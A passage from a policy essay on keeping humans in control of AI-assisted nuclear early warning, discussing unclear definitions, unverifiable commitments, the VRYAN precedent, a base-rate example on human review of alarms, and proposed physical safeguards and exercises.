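Even the broad texts are hard to apply. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop describes a weapon that needs a person to select and authorise specific targets, but does not cover what that person would do when the task is "informing" a President. The Pentagon's recent request for warning software allows automatic alerts, and nobody has said publicly whether such an alert would be an action critical to informing the President. If it were, meeting the American promise would require a person at that step. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance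 at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by human control, meaningful human control or a human in the loop.

In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) says the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on putting the principle into practice. Such talks could have begun at the 2026 NPT conference, but it ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi that November did not settle these definitions.

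None of the commitments provides for verification either. A state could change a launch system from manual to automatic with new software, and satellites would not detect the change. Even inspectors would learn only which program was running on the day they visited, and no nuclear power is likely to let them inspect it. Perimeter had been running for about eight years before it became an open secret in 1993. A state could hide an automatic system it wanted as insurance against a surprise attack, though it would have to disclose one it wanted to use as a threat.

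Verification would be easier if states promised a physical safeguard. Kimball proposes that AI programs for early warning remain physically disconnected from launch authority. Without revealing codes or software, a government could show visitors a model of a launch console in which a person has to close a circuit by hand. This would not rule out a second route to a launch, but it would give other governments more information than a general statement does. Kimball also suggests that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI, which could at least force governments to define their terms.

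### A person with only the machine's evidence

A state can keep all these promises and still launch on a false alarm. Before the false alarms of autumn 1983, the Soviet Union was using a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to the Soviet alert during NATO's Able Archer exercise. People made every decision about that alert, but the estimate they were given largely reflected their own assumptions.

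Having a person check a detector's alarms is useful only if that person can have good reasons to disagree with the detector. In the earlier example of a crisis, 91% of the alarms were real. Suppose an officer must approve each alarm before it goes to the President and wrongly rejects 1% of the real ones. If the officer sees only the software's summary, and so rejects just 10% of the false alarms, about 92% of the approved alarms will be real, which is hardly better than the detector alone. If the officer can also compare the raw sensor data and rejects 90% of the false alarms, the figure rises to about 99%.

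The first officer is also likely to be overconfident, because people in experiments readily accept a machine's wrong answer. The President may then treat the officer's approval as an independent check, although the officer had nothing to check the alarm against. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask what part AI played in the evidence.

Critics could reply that people are not obviously better at making this decision than machines. Kimball himself worries that the few people who can order a nuclear strike could behave irrationally, and Rendall and colleagues grant that delegating to AI could lead to more rational decisions. A well-tested program might judge sensor data better than a frightened President. But no one can test it on real nuclear attacks, and the same fault could affect every decision it made. A person can also reject a warning that has met every formal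 condition, as Petrov did, though at the risk of rejecting a real one.

Keeping the launch decision with people is therefore worthwhile even when their information is poor, because it rules out the fastest way a faulty sensor could start a war. To make this safeguard stronger, a government would have to specify what information those people see. It could require that at least one adviser in the emergency conference has examined sensor data that did not pass through the warning software, and can tell the President whether that data agrees with the software's output.

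Exercises could measure how much protection human approval adds. Staff would send officers a mix of simulated attacks and false alarms. Some officers would see only the software's summary, others would also see the raw data, and staff would record how often each group rejected each kind of alarm. If the officers who saw only the summary rejected real and false alarms at the same rate, their approval would be no evidence that an attack was real.
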